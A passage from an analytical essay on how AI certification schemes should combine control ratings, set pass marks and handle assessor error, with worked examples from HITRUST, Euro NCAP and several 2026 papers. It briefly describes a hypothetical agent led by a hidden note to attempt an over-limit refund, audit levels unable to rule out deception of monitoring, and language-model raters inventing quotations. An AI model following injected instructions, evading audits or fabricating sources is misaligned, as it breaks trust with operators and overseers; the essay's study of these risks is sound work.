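$$G = \varepsilon^{\,1-T},$$

where $T$ is the weighted total. A higher $T$ always gives a higher $G$, so this score puts applicants in exactly the same order as the weighted total. All the extra strictness comes from the choice of $\varepsilon$:

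| Value of an unmet control | Applicant A | Applicant B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 56.2%, fail | 35.5%, fail |
| 0.3 | 86.0%, pass | 76.3%, fail |
| 0.5 | 91.7%, pass | 85.6%, pass |

No value of $\varepsilon$ certifies B and refuses A.

*Stop Shipping AI Agents on Faith* (Bousetouane, 2026) uses a geometric mean to combine four scores into an index of whether an AI agent is ready for release. The scores, each from 0 to 100, cover the agent's behaviour in tests, the quality of its instructions and other context, its compliance with rules, and the governance around it. Problems such as a prohibited use or a critical safety failure trigger a "hard block", which caps the index at 64, just below the 65 needed for release with caveats. Missing evidence for any of the four scores also blocks release.

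Bousetouane tested the index on 12 configurations of healthcare and finance agents, built with three models and either weak or strong context. Each configuration went through 25 turns to set its score and ten turns with different traps to decide whether it passed or failed. Four passed and eight failed, giving 32 pairs of one passing and one failing configuration. Bousetouane reports that the index ranked 98% of these pairs correctly, counting one tie as half right.

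The published scores give little support to either the geometric mean or the blocks. The blocks changed none of the 12 scores, because every blocked configuration had already scored below 57. A plain average of the four dimensions also ranks 31 of the 32 pairs correctly, or 97% (Bousetouane reports 94%, which doesn't match the scores). The geometric mean does better only because of rounding. These two configurations account for the difference:

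| Configuration | Behaviour | Context | Compliance | Governance | Average | Geometric mean | Result on the new traps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare, weak model | 52.04 | 92 | 92 | 93 | 82.3 | 80.00 | Fail |
| Finance, mid-sized model | 96 | 72 | 75 | 79 | 80.5 | 80.00 | Pass |

Before rounding, the healthcare agent is about 0.005 points ahead on the geometric mean too. Its good scores for context, compliance and governance offset its poor behaviour score enough for it to be labelled "ready with caveats". The index has a hard block for insufficient capability for the level of risk, but it did not apply here, so including a veto in the index did not prevent that label.

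Ranking by the lowest of the four scores would have ordered all 32 pairs correctly. This is suggestive, but there were only 12 configurations, and it's easy to find a rule that fits once the results are known. The outcome was also another test by the same software, not a record of harm in use. Bousetouane works for the company that develops the index.

### Vetoes before a total

A veto blocks certification when an indispensable control fails, however high the total score. The US Defense Department applies this rule to the requirements that contractors may not defer. Lonkar proposes the same for document-reading software, which would need both a sufficient overall score and an acceptable error rate on each of seven critical points, such as amounts, currencies and minus signs.

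The owner then has to decide whether the controls that carry a veto also count toward the score. If they do, every applicant that passes them in the 18-control scheme already has 15 of the 40 points and needs only 17 of the other 25, or 68%, to reach the 80% pass mark. If only the other 15 controls count, an applicant needs 20 of the 25 points. B has 16 of those 25, so it falls one point short under the first option and four short under the second.

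Vetoes also make it safer to lower the pass mark, because they protect the critical controls. The owner could lower it to 75%, which would certify B and still refuse A. But the owner would have to accept that the new mark would also certify an applicant that lacks three of the five high controls.

The best argument for compensation is that one safeguard can replace another. Suppose A does little testing before release but gives each new version to a few users first, watches closely for problems and can withdraw it within minutes. If the system drafts internal emails, this may protect people as well as testing would, yet a veto on "testing before release" would still deny A certification. The veto would be right if the system sets doses of medicine, because the first few users could be badly hurt.

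An owner can allow substitutes without returning to a plain total. One way is to accept either of two controls, so the condition becomes $\max(r_j, r_k) \ge m$. Another is to base the veto on a result, such as finding serious faults before they can hurt anyone. Both methods accept only substitutes that address the same danger, whereas the weighted total would also let A make up for missing tests with good password rules.

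Each veto will eventually block an applicant that most people think is sound, and the owner will be under pressure to make an exception, so a long list of vetoes tends to lead to waivers. If exceptions become routine, the owner is deciding in private negotiations, and buyers can't tell what the certificate requires. Five vetoes that the owner never waives may protect buyers better than thirty that it often waives. If the owner grants waivers, it should publish them with the certificate and rewrite any veto that it keeps waiving.

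### Minimums for each area

Euro NCAP, a European programme that tests new cars and gives them up to five stars for safety, limits compensation between broad areas. Under Euro NCAP's *Overall Assessment Protocol* (2026), a car can earn 100 points in each of four stages: Safe Driving, Crash Avoidance, Crash Protection and Post-Crash Safety. Five stars normally require 80 points in every stage, four stars require 70, and so on down to 40 for one star. The worst stage therefore sets the rating. (Some minimums are lower in 2026 and 2027 to give manufacturers time to adapt.)

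Euro NCAP also calculates a weighted average, but uses it only to choose the best cars of the year. This is close to Lonkar's advice to keep scores for ranking. Crash Protection has half the weight and Post-Crash Safety only a tenth, so a car with 95 points in each of the first three stages and 45 in Post-Crash Safety averages 90% but gets one star. Euro NCAP's *Assessment Protocol* (2021), which set the rules for 2023 and 2024, already separated stars from rankings. For five stars, it required at least 80% for protecting adults and children in the car, and 70% for protecting pedestrians and for driver-assistance technology.

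A high total can still hide a failure within a stage. Rear impact is worth five of the 100 points for Crash Protection, so a car that scored zero on it could still get 95. Euro NCAP therefore adds vetoes, which it calls backstops. If a key body region gets a red rating in a crash test, such as the neck in a rear impact, the car can get no more than four stars.

Another backstop, for safeguards that work better together, is to make credit for one depend on the other. A car gets no credit for avoiding frontal collisions with pedestrians and cyclists unless it also earns at least 10 of the 20 points for protecting them when it hits them. A certifier could similarly withhold the points for logging until the provider has people who read the logs.

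Euro NCAP also lets a car use up to five surplus points from one of the first three stages to make up a shortfall in an adjacent stage. A car with 75 points for Crash Protection can still get five stars if its Crash Avoidance score is at least five points above the minimum. Surplus points for Safe Driving can't help with Crash Protection because the two stages aren't adjacent. Euro NCAP explains that technologies in adjacent stages partly address the same crashes, and that the rule makes the ratings more stable.

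How well such minimums work for AI controls depends on how the owner divides the controls into areas. If each class of importance is an area with a minimum of 80%, an applicant needs four of the five high controls, eight of the ten low ones, and all three critical ones, since each critical control has a third of the weight in its area. If the owner divides the controls by subject instead, a critical control in any area worth 25 points or more has at most 20% of the weight there, and an applicant can again pass without it.

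### A weighted majority

An owner who trusts only the order of the ratings can count requirements instead of adding ratings. This is the idea behind ELECTRE TRI, which compares each option with fixed profiles. In its simplest form, majority-rule sorting, the owner sets a standard $b_i$ and a veto level $v_i$ for each requirement. The applicant passes if

$$\sum_{i:\, r_i \ge b_i} w_i \ge t \quad\text{and}\quad r_i \ge v_i \text{ for every } i.$$

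The requirements that meet their standards must therefore have enough of the total weight, and no rating may fall below its veto level $v_i$. If a requirement has no veto, the owner sets $v_i$ at the bottom of the scale.

Changing the numbers assigned to the ratings doesn't affect this rule's result. If HITRUST used the rule with "mostly compliant" as the standard, the provider with 29 "mostly compliant" requirements would meet it on all 44, whatever number that rating had. The provider with seven missing controls would meet the standard on requirements carrying 84% of the weight, but a veto on any of the seven would deny it certification.

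The weights still need a justification, but they only determine which groups of requirements are sufficient together, so the owner no longer has to treat them as rates of exchange between scores. A panel can check the weights by asking, for each of several groups that barely pass, whether it would accept an applicant that met the standard on only those requirements.

However, the rule discards a lot of information. A rating just below the standard counts the same as one just above the veto level, and an excellent rating counts the same as one that just meets the standard. With controls that are only met or unmet, the weighted majority equals the weighted total, so only the veto stops A. The full version of ELECTRE TRI can give partial credit for a near miss, but the owner must decide how large a gap still counts as near, which requires more than an ordinal scale.

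### Judging claims without a score

*R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) proposes a method for authorising AI systems without using a score. The evaluator writes down specific claims about the system and marks each one as supported, refuted, unresolved or not applicable. The system can't go into full use while a claim that matters is refuted, or while an absolute prohibition or a claim about severe or irreversible harm remains unresolved.

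Srivastava describes a hypothetical customer-service agent that can issue refunds. In three of 20 tests, a note with hidden instructions leads the agent to attempt a refund above its limit, which refutes the claim that such notes can't override the refund policy. In another 25 tests, the evaluator forces the agent to attempt excessive refunds, and none goes through.

A scoring scheme might well give full marks for 25 clean results out of 25. Srivastava leaves the claim unresolved because those results are compatible with a failure rate of up to 13.7%, above the 10% limit fixed in advance. The company then adds a check on its server that the model can't bypass, and an independent team runs 60 more attempts without a failure. This lowers the upper bound to 6.0%, which is below the limit and supports the claim.

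Even then, the agent can't go into full use, because no evidence from realistic operation shows that the absolute prohibition on unauthorised refunds holds. It may handle 5% of customer requests in a 30-day pilot, as long as the server check stays in place. The pilot could supply the missing evidence, but no number of correct refunds can prove that an unauthorised one will never happen, so someone still has to decide when the evidence is enough.

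Under R-BED, A and B can't be judged on their 18 ratings alone. A's missing tests would probably leave some claims unresolved, and R-BED would block A if any of those claims concerned severe harm. B could go ahead if its nine gaps affected only minor claims.

Srivastava requires each waiver to have a written reason, a named approver and an expiry date. A waiver does not change the status of the claim, so a refuted claim stays refuted in the record. This makes it harder for managers to forget what they have accepted.

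Srivastava lists seven hypotheses about the method but has tested none of them. One is that its rules block decisions that experts consider unsupported without also blocking many that they consider sound. Whether rules can do this is the main practical question about any veto, and it can't be answered using an invented agent.

### Who chooses the vetoes?

In these proposals, people close to the system or to the tool that assesses it often choose the limits. Lupo and colleagues leave thresholds to the company's managers and board. Bousetouane includes a list of blocking conditions in the index the company develops. Lonkar gives the choice to whoever is responsible for the work the software supports.

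A company can reasonably choose its own limits for internal decisions. A certificate is meant for buyers, so the scheme owner should choose the vetoes and consult both buyers and the people whom the system could harm. Otherwise, the vetoes may leave out a failure that barely harms the provider, even if it seriously harms others.

The list should also vary with the system's use. Lonkar points out that a wrong date is a moderate problem in a search index but a critical one if the date sets a legal deadline. One list for every AI system would be too strict for some uses and too lenient for others.

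An owner can start by listing the ways a system could cause serious harm. A missing control should veto certification if the other controls, however good, can't prevent one of these harms. If either of two controls could prevent the harm, the veto should apply only when both are missing. Choosing vetoes this way still takes judgement, but outsiders can challenge that judgement more easily than a weight of 5.

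Experiments can help settle such disputes. Srivastava suggests running the same tests with a control switched on and off. In a hypothetical example, failures lead to harm in 12 of 40 cases without the control and in one of 80 with it, so the control seems to cut the rate of harm by a factor of 24. A cautious comparison of the upper bound with the control and the lower bound without it supports a reduction of only 59%.

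Vetoes based on low error rates need far more testing. Lonkar calculates that an assessor needs about 2,995 independent cases without an error to show with 95% confidence that errors occur less than once in a thousand cases. If the assessor wants 95% confidence in all seven of Lonkar's critical limits together and splits the 5% chance of being wrong equally among them, the number rises to about 4,940 for each limit. Pages from the same document don't count as independent cases, so the assessor may need many more pages than cases.

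Lonkar and Srivastava both want limits fixed before anyone sees the test results. An owner who sets a limit afterwards can choose one that a favoured applicant just meets, so the veto stops only the applicants the owner already wanted to refuse.

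## How should the pass mark be set, and how often will it be wrong?

Even if the owner fixes the pass mark in advance, it may be too low or too high. A total of 80% means that the applicant earned four fifths of the points on one scheme's list, using that scheme's weights and ratings. It doesn't mean that the system is 80% safe or that four fifths of the dangers are under control. The same mark can therefore be much stricter in one scheme than in another, as with the Defense Department's 80%.

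### The reasons behind HITRUST's marks

HITRUST announced its pass marks of 83 and 62 for the AI certificates without giving a reason for either. No published evidence seems to link these marks, or the round 80% used in other schemes, to an acceptable level of risk.

The closest thing to an explanation is in an older risk analysis guide from HITRUST (2019), which covers its general security certificates. The guide converts scores into 15 maturity levels. A score of 62 is the start of Level 3, at which a company has policies and procedures for most or all of its controls and has implemented "many" of them. HITRUST does not explain why implementing "many" controls is enough.

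A pass mark of 62 also now requires considerably more implementation than it once did. In that guide, policy, procedure and implementation were worth 25 points each. A company with perfect documents had 50 points and needed 12 of the 25 points for implementation, or 48%. HITRUST then introduced the present weights, which give the same company 35 points for its documents. Without points from the two optional levels, it now needs 27 of the 40 points for implementation, or 67.5%.

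In HITRUST's example, a hospital that encrypts most of its laptops scored 66.25 in the 2019 guide. With the same ratings and the new weights, it scores 62.5, only half a point above the pass mark. The later guide, HITRUST (2020), prints 62.25, which is an arithmetic error. HITRUST also moved the boundaries between ratings. A control operating on 65% of a company's systems earned three quarters of the points under the 2019 boundaries and half under the 2020 boundaries.

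The other mark, 83, is where Level 4 begins in the same table. At that level, a company also routinely measures many of its controls. An ai1 assessment doesn't cover measurement, so a score of 83 on it can't show that a company does this, even if HITRUST took the number from the table.

HITRUST has published data that support a different number, 79. In a 2019 press release, it reported from ten years of assessments that controls scoring 79 or more have a 99% likelihood of continuing to operate in a similar way. This supports checking high scorers less often, as HITRUST proposed, but it doesn't show that the controls are sufficient. An ai2 applicant that leaves out the optional levels can't score above 75, so it can't reach 79.

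### How examiners set pass marks

Licensing examiners face the same problem and have developed methods for it. One is the Angoff method, which William Angoff, an American testing specialist, described in 1971. Each expert on a panel imagines a candidate who is only just competent and estimates the chance that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of an expert's estimates is the score that the expert expects this candidate to get, and the average of these sums across the panel becomes the pass mark. Panels often revise their estimates after discussing them and looking at how real candidates did.

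A panel could do the same for the invented scheme with 18 controls. Suppose one expert thinks a barely acceptable provider would have each critical control with a probability of 95%, each high control with 80% and each low control with 60%. The expected score is

$$15(0.95) + 15(0.80) + 10(0.60) = 32.25 \text{ points},$$

or 80.6%. A stricter expert who says 99%, 90% and 70% arrives at 88.4%. Applicant A, with its 87.5%, passes one expert's mark and fails the other's.

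The 80% mark would at least mean something if an owner derived it this way. But if the mark is the two experts' average of 84.5%, A can still pass while missing a critical control, even though both experts expect a borderline provider to have nearly all of them. The method combines the panel's beliefs about each control into one expected total, which applicants can reach in ways the panel never considered.

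The borderline-group method bases the pass mark on real candidates instead of an imaginary one. Medical schools use it for practical exams, where an examiner fills in a checklist and also judges the candidate's overall performance. The pass mark is the median checklist score of the candidates whom examiners judged borderline.

For AI systems, experts would have to examine many providers without seeing their totals and pick out the borderline ones. Suppose they find five, with totals of 71, 76, 80, 84 and 91%. The median is 80%, but it would be 82% without the lowest provider and 78% without the highest. Five providers are too few to set the pass mark to within a few points, and such a wide range would also suggest that the total is a poor guide to what the experts care about.

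The *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* (2014), published jointly by three American professional associations, require testers to document the reasons and procedures behind a pass mark. They also call for estimates of how often candidates would get the same verdict if they took the exam again. For licensing exams, the mark should depend on what competent work requires, not on how many people the board would like to pass. A certifier could meet these requirements by publishing who sat on the panel, how far its members disagreed and how many verdicts would change if the mark moved by a few points.

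The methods carry over less well. Examiners have usually worked with many barely competent doctors, but few people have seen enough barely safe AI agents to know what one looks like, and next year's agents may be different. Exam questions also only sample a larger subject, so a wrong answer about one disease is only weak evidence that a candidate is a bad doctor, whereas a missing control is itself a gap an attacker can use.

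### The cost of each error

A verdict is wrong if it certifies an unsafe system (a *false pass*) or refuses a safe one (a *false refusal*). An unsafe system is one with more risk than its buyers should accept. Raising the pass mark produces fewer false passes but more false refusals, so the right mark depends on how bad each error is.

Let $q$ be the probability that the system is unsafe, given everything the assessor has found. Call the cost of a false pass $C_P$ and the cost of a false refusal $C_R$. Certifying has an expected cost of $qC_P$, and refusing has an expected cost of $(1-q)C_R$. The owner should certify when

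$$qC_P < (1-q)C_R, \quad\text{or equivalently}\quad q < \frac{C_R}{C_R + C_P}.$$

Suppose refusing a safe agent that pays invoices costs $1 million in delays and lost savings, and certifying an unsafe one costs $19 million in fraud. The owner should certify the agent only if the chance that it is unsafe is below 1/20, or 5%. If refusing a safe system still costs $1 million but certifying an unsafe one costs $4 million, as it might for a tool that drafts internal emails, the limit is 20%. If certifying an unsafe one costs $99 million, as it might for a system that sets doses of medicine, the limit is 1%.

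A weighted total can't be compared with these limits until somebody turns it into a probability. In its 2019 guide, HITRUST describes its totals as "likelihood estimators" for the failure of controls, but doesn't give the likelihood that goes with a score of 62. An owner would need records like the following, for 1,000 imaginary applicants whose true condition later became known:

| Weighted total | Safe | Unsafe | Share unsafe |
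|---|---|---|---|
| 90–100% | 350 | 10 | 2.8% |
| 80–89% | 350 | 20 | 5.4% |
| 70–79% | 150 | 30 | 16.7% |
| Below 70% | 50 | 40 | 44.4% |

With these records, the pass mark should be 70% for the email tool and 90% for the invoice agent. For the medicine system, even the best group is unsafe 2.8% of the time, so no total is high enough and its owner needs better evidence.

An owner could easily choose the wrong mark for the invoice agent by looking at all certified applicants together. With a mark of 80%, only 4.1% of them are unsafe, which is below the 5% limit. But the unsafe share is above 5% among applicants scoring 80 to 89%, and the overall figure is lower only because applicants with higher scores are safer. The mistake is small in this case, since errors over the 1,000 applicants cost $770 million with a mark of 80% and $740 million with a mark of 90%.

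The right pass mark also depends on what share of applicants are unsafe. If 30% were unsafe instead of 10%, and safe and unsafe applicants scored as before, 9.9% of those scoring 90% or more would be unsafe, and the invoice agent's pass mark of 90% would be too lenient. The unsafe share could rise if the certificate became a condition for selling to large buyers and weaker providers started to apply.

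Two applicants with the same total can also have different chances of being unsafe. The second row of the table gives applicant A a 5.4% chance, but that is far too low if providers that, like A, skip testing before release often turn out to be unsafe. An owner with good records should estimate the probability from the full set of ratings.

The relative harm of the two errors is harder to agree on than the formula. A false refusal mostly hurts the provider, which pays for the assessment and can complain, while a false pass may hurt people who have never heard of the scheme. A scheme owner that listens mainly to its customers will probably give false refusals too much weight.

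### When the assessor is wrong

So far the ratings themselves have been correct. Suppose instead that an assessor has a 2% chance of marking a met control as unmet, independently for each control. If every control must be met, a fully compliant applicant passes only if the assessor makes no such mistake. With $n$ controls, the chance of a false refusal is

$$1 - 0.98^n,$$

which is 30% for 18 controls and 59% for 44. With the 110 requirements of the Defense Department's list, it would be 89%. To keep false refusals down to 5% with 44 controls, the assessor could be wrong about only one met control in 860.

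With a weighted total, an applicant can still pass despite such mistakes. In the scheme with 18 controls, a fully compliant applicant fails only if mistakes lower its score by more than eight points, which happens about once in 400 assessments. But an applicant with real gaps can pass for the same reason. The next table adds a 10% chance that the assessor marks an unmet control as met.

| Applicant | Every control must be met | Weighted total of at least 80% |
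|---|---|---|
| Meets all 18 controls | 30% chance of refusal | 0.25% chance of refusal |
| Lacks one critical control | 7% chance of a certificate | 95% chance of a certificate |

If the missing control is indispensable, this applicant wrongly passes 95% of the time. Better assessors would not help, because the applicant's total reaches the pass mark even when they score every control correctly.

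The advantage of the total also depends on mistakes being independent. Suppose nine assessors in ten never mark a met control as unmet, and the tenth does so 20% of the time. The average error rate is still 2%, but the mistakes all fall on the tenth assessor's applicants. The rule that every control must be met then refuses 9.8% of fully compliant applicants, and the total refuses 4.3%. Adding up 18 ratings from one harsh assessor doesn't average out the harshness, so a scheme also needs to compare assessors with each other.

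Research on licensing exams generally finds that pass/fail decisions are more consistent when they are based on the total score than when candidates must pass every part. Each part has fewer questions than the whole exam, so luck affects its score more, and bad luck in any one part can fail a candidate. Consistency is a weaker argument for using the total if each part covers a skill that a doctor can't do without, because a candidate who lacks one of those skills can still pass.

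### Second attempts

Most licensing boards let candidates try again, and certifiers do too. In 1989 Jason Millman, a specialist in educational measurement, showed that each further attempt raises the chance that an unqualified candidate passes, so a board should consider the number of attempts when it sets the pass mark.

If every control must be met, rechecking the failed controls prevents most false refusals. Suppose an assessor independently rechecks each control marked unmet, and the applicant has changed nothing. With 18 controls, the chance of refusing a fully compliant applicant falls from 30% to 0.7%. But the applicant without a critical control now has two chances to be passed by mistake, and its chance of a certificate rises from 7% to 19%.

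Under a weighted total, repeat attempts matter most for applicants close to the mark, because errors average out well for those far from it. B is one point short, so it passes if the assessor overlooks one of its nine gaps and makes no mistake in the other direction. With the error rates above, B has a 52% chance of passing at the first attempt and a 77% chance of passing at least once in two attempts.

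A scheme can limit this by requiring an applicant to show what it has changed before reapplying. The scheme should also recheck some controls that the assessor marked as met. If it rechecks only failures, all its corrections go in the applicant's favour.

### How far assessors agree

The 2% error rate was an assumption, and evidence from AI evaluation suggests it is too low for anything that requires judgement. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) collects measurements of how closely people and automated graders agree when they score AI systems.

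Measurements of agreement between assessors usually correct for chance, because two assessors who each mark 95% of controls as met at random will agree on 90.5% of them on average. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa, for two assessors, and Krippendorff's alpha, for two or more, set chance agreement at 0 and perfect agreement at 1.

In one study that Caban cites, two human graders agreed with each other at a kappa of 0.835. A simple program that looked for expected words in the answers agreed with each of them at a kappa of 0.049, hardly better than chance. A single language model reached 0.567, and a panel of three models did worse, at 0.432.

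Even a score of 0.835 leaves room for many wrong verdicts. If half of the answers were good, that score would mean the two people disagreed on about 8% of all answers. Assuming they made independent mistakes at the same rate, each would be wrong about 4% of the time. At that error rate, a rule requiring every control to be met would refuse 52% of fully compliant applicants with 18 controls and 83% of those with 44.

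Experts can agree much less than this. Caban cites another study in which three certified psychiatrists rated how language models responded to people with mental health problems. Their intraclass correlation, which measures agreement on a similar scale, was between 0.087 and 0.295. Their alpha was negative, meaning that they agreed less than they would by chance. Caban concludes that in such cases nobody has defined clearly enough what the raters should measure, and that lowering the required agreement would be the wrong response.

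Caban also measured agreement in his own survey of 55 papers on evaluating AI agents. He and three language models each coded every paper. The four raters had an alpha of 0.834 on which measure of agreement a paper reported, if any, but only 0.536 on whether that measure suited the study's design. Their estimates of how many papers had a problem ranged from 61% to 84%. The language models had to quote the sentences behind their answers, and 8 to 10% of those quotations did not exist in the papers.

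Three of those four raters were software, so the figures may not hold for human auditors, but the contrast between facts and judgements probably does. Two assessors should usually agree on whether a company has a written policy for logging. They are much more likely to differ on whether it tested adequately before release, and testing is often the more important control. HITRUST's 2020 guide tells assessors to treat the boundaries between its ratings as illustrative and always apply judgement, which leaves room for such differences.

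Caban proposes an alpha of at least 0.80 for scores used to decide deployment or certification. This target is sensible, though partly a convention, like the pass marks. Of the 55 papers, 26 reported no measure of agreement that corrects for chance. A scheme owner could do better fairly cheaply by sending two assessors to a sample of applicants and publishing how often they disagreed on ratings and on verdicts.

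High agreement still doesn't prove that the ratings are right. Caban gives the example of a program that checks answers about the capital of France for the word "Paris". It would accept "Paris is not the capital" every time. Two assessors who follow the same bad checklist can likewise agree perfectly and both be wrong.

### Starting from an acceptable failure rate

An owner can avoid having to interpret a total score by deciding how often a system may fail, then testing whether it fails less often than that. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes this method for certifying high-risk AI systems under laws such as the EU's AI Act.

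Their procedure has two stages. A public authority first sets the acceptable probability of failure, $\delta$, and describes the conditions under which the system must work. They compare choosing $\delta$ to setting a speed limit, which also means accepting some accidents in exchange for mobility. The developer then tests the system and calculates an upper bound on its true failure rate. The system gets a certificate only if the bound is no higher than $\delta$.

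The tests start with inputs that the system classifies correctly, such as photographs of pedestrians. A program makes many slightly altered copies of each input, for example by adding noise, and records the highest confidence the system gives to any wrong answer for each copy. If these confidence values follow a bell curve, possibly after a mathematical transformation, the program can estimate how often an alteration would cause a mistake. It averages the estimates over all the inputs and adds a margin for sampling error. The program doesn't need access to the model's internals.

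Levy and Perl illustrate the procedure with a car's automatic emergency brake. They borrow the limit from aviation, where a critical function such as flight control may fail at most once in a billion hours, so $\delta = 10^{-9}$. The authority divides this budget among causes of failure, including glare, a scratched lens and electronic noise. It weights each cause by how often the car meets it:

$$\sum_i \omega_i\, P(\text{failure in condition } i) \le \delta.$$

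Suppose noise is always present, glare occurs in 10% of hours and scratches affect 1% of hours. The authority could then allow failure rates of $4 \times 10^{-10}$, $4 \times 10^{-9}$ and $2 \times 10^{-8}$ respectively, which add up to $10^{-9}$ when each is multiplied by how often its condition occurs. This is also a weighted sum, but the weights are frequencies and the values being weighted are failure probabilities, so the total is an expected failure rate and the limit has a definite meaning.

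The braking case has no test results, and its limit is far beyond what the method could show. For the margin of error, Levy and Perl use Hoeffding's inequality, which requires

$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1/\alpha)}{2\delta^2}$$

test photographs to support a limit of $\delta$ with confidence $1-\alpha$, even if the estimated failure rate is zero. For $\delta = 10^{-9}$ and 99% confidence, that is about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ photographs. At a million photographs a second, the test would take more than 70,000 years. A simpler test that counts failures directly and finds none would need 4.6 billion independent cases, which is far fewer but still impractical for many systems.

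The estimates aren't precise enough for such a limit either. In a check on text with typing errors, the method estimated robustness at 94.44% when the true figure was 94.61%. An error of 0.17 percentage points is small enough for many purposes, but it is 1.7 million times the braking limit.

Testing is practical for less extreme limits, but it still produces both kinds of error. If a system makes no mistakes in Lonkar's 2,995 cases, an owner can be 95% confident that it errs less than once in a thousand cases. A system that errs once in 2,000 cases is well within the limit, yet it has a 78% chance of making at least one mistake in the test and being refused. One that errs once in 10,000 cases still has a 26% chance of refusal. An owner can reduce these false refusals by running many more cases and allowing a few mistakes. Levy and Perl acknowledge that their cautious bounds can also force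 a developer to retrain or abandon a system that is safe enough.

The method is harder to apply to general-purpose models. Its proof assumes that the data follow a bell curve, and they often don't when a language model receives text with typing errors. Levy and Perl then suggest narrowing the conditions the certificate covers until the data fit the curve, or counting every possible case, which is only feasible for small sets of inputs. Narrowing the conditions makes the certificate less useful but easier to earn, which benefits the developer in the same way as a ruling that a control doesn't apply. Levy and Perl are therefore right to want the certificate to list the conditions it leaves out.

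A certifier would also find it difficult to describe all the conditions in which people will use a chatbot, or to define failure when a question has many good answers. The method covers random variation but not deliberate attacks, in which someone searches for the one input that works. Levy and Perl also leave unfamiliar inputs and fairness outside the certificate, and list the governance of general-purpose models as an open problem. Their approach suits a system with a narrow task and a clear definition of failure. A certifier could use it for a few critical controls, such as a filter that must catch a given share of attacks, and check the other controls in the usual way.

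### Stating confidence apart from the verdict

A pass mark combines how good the applicant is with how sure the assessor must be. A provider could score the same 87.5% in a three-week document review or a year of inspections. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels for stating the auditor's confidence separately, so an auditor could conclude with high assurance that a company's safeguards are very poor.

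The levels apply to audits of companies that develop the most capable AI systems. The costs and dates in the table are rough estimates from January 2026, and the dates for the two highest levels depend on large investments.

| Level | Length of the audit | What the auditor still can't rule out | Cost | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000–600,000 | Already |
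| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Problems outside the sample; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Deception that compromises the monitoring itself | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Entirely new ways of evading checks | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

At AAL-1, auditors test one system from the outside and rely mostly on what the company tells them for the rest. At AAL-2, they repeat some of the company's own tests, interview staff and check that the model they examined is the one the company deployed. Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a minimum for all developers of such systems and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones.

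Choosing an audit level follows the same logic as the cost rule. Suppose an AAL-2 audit costs $550,000 more than an AAL-1 audit and lowers the chance of a false pass from 5% to 3%. The AAL-2 audit is worth the extra money if a false pass costs $100 million, because it saves $2 million on average, but not if a false pass costs $19 million, because it then saves only $380,000 on average.

An assurance level isn't a probability, so an owner can't put it directly into the formula. Nobody has measured how often audits at each level reach the wrong conclusion, and the 5% and 3% above are invented. A buyer can still use the level to see which kinds of mistake or deception the auditor couldn't have detected. If certificates stated the level next to the verdict, a buyer with a lot to lose could refuse to rely on a pass at AAL-1.

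## Do point scores predict what happens afterwards?

Crude sums predict outcomes surprisingly well, which is the best argument for using them in certification. *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (Dawes, 1979) compared people's judgement with formulas that used the same information. The table gives the correlation between each kind of prediction and the actual result, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 means no relationship.

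| Prediction | Human judges | Random weights | Equal weights | Weights fitted to past results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis in 861 patients | 0.28 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Grades of 90 Illinois students (judges from Illinois) | 0.33 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Grades of the same students (judges from Oregon) | 0.37 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later staff ratings of 111 Oregon students | 0.19 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
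| Values of ellipses in a laboratory task | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.97 | – |

A computer drew 10,000 sets of random weights for each study. The researchers fixed only the direction of each weight, so that a better test score always counted in a student's favour.

Equal weights predicted better than the judges in all five rows, and better than the fitted weights in three of four comparisons. Fitted weights were clearly better for the psychiatric patients, where there were 861 cases for 11 inputs. The Illinois study had only 90 students for ten inputs, and with so few cases a formula also fits chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimates that fitted weights need at least 15 to 20 cases per input before they do better than equal ones.

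Some of the comparisons with human judges were weak. The judges who predicted the Illinois grades were other students, and the 0.19 for Oregon's admissions committee is based on only 23 of the 111 students, because the committee had changed its rating scale.

The statistician Howard Wainer had made the general argument in 1976, in a paper subtitled "It Don't Make No Nevermind". If every input points the right way and all are on a common scale, replacing the best weights with equal ones usually costs little accuracy. Two inputs are enough to see why. If $X$ and $Y$ are on a common scale and have a correlation of $r$, then

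$$\text{corr}(X+2Y,\; 2X+Y) = \frac{4+5r}{5+4r}.$$

The two sums weight the inputs in opposite ways, but their correlation is 0.80 when the inputs are uncorrelated and 0.93 when the correlation between the inputs, $r$, is 0.5. The sums differ greatly only when the inputs are negatively correlated, and at $r = -0.8$ the correlation between the sums is zero.

In the 18-control scheme, totals with weights of 5, 3 and 1 correlate at 0.83 with a plain count of controls, if the gaps are unrelated and every control is missing equally often. If each pair of controls has a correlation of 0.3, because careful providers tend to have most of them, the 0.83 rises to 0.97. An owner who only wants to rank providers therefore needn't worry much about whether a critical control gets a weight of 4 or 5.

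Remus and Jenicke objected that correlations leave out the consequences of wrong decisions, such as refusing a good student. Dawes replied that most choices involve picking the best of what is available, and that a good ranking is enough for that. This reply doesn't help a certifier, who has no fixed number of certificates to hand out and must decide whether each applicant is good enough.

The correlations are also modest. Suppose a certifier passes the higher-scoring half of its applicants, and its scores have a 0.48 correlation with safety, the figure equal weights achieved for the Oregon students. If scores and safety are both normally distributed, 66% of the applicants that pass will be in the safer half. The committee's correlation of 0.19 would give 56%, and choosing at random would give 50%.

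One of Dawes's examples does have a pass mark. It subtracts how often a couple argues from how often they make love, and predicts a happy marriage if the result is above zero. Harford (2026) recounts in *The surprising power of simple predictions* that the rule was right for 28 of 30 happy couples and all 12 unhappy ones. The researchers could trust zero as a pass mark because they had asked the couples whether they were happy. A certifier also needs to check its pass mark against actual outcomes, but the outcome it cares about is much rarer and harder to observe than an unhappy marriage.

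Equal weights would not stop Applicant A either, since it has 17 of the 18 controls, or 94%.

### Weights taken from outcomes

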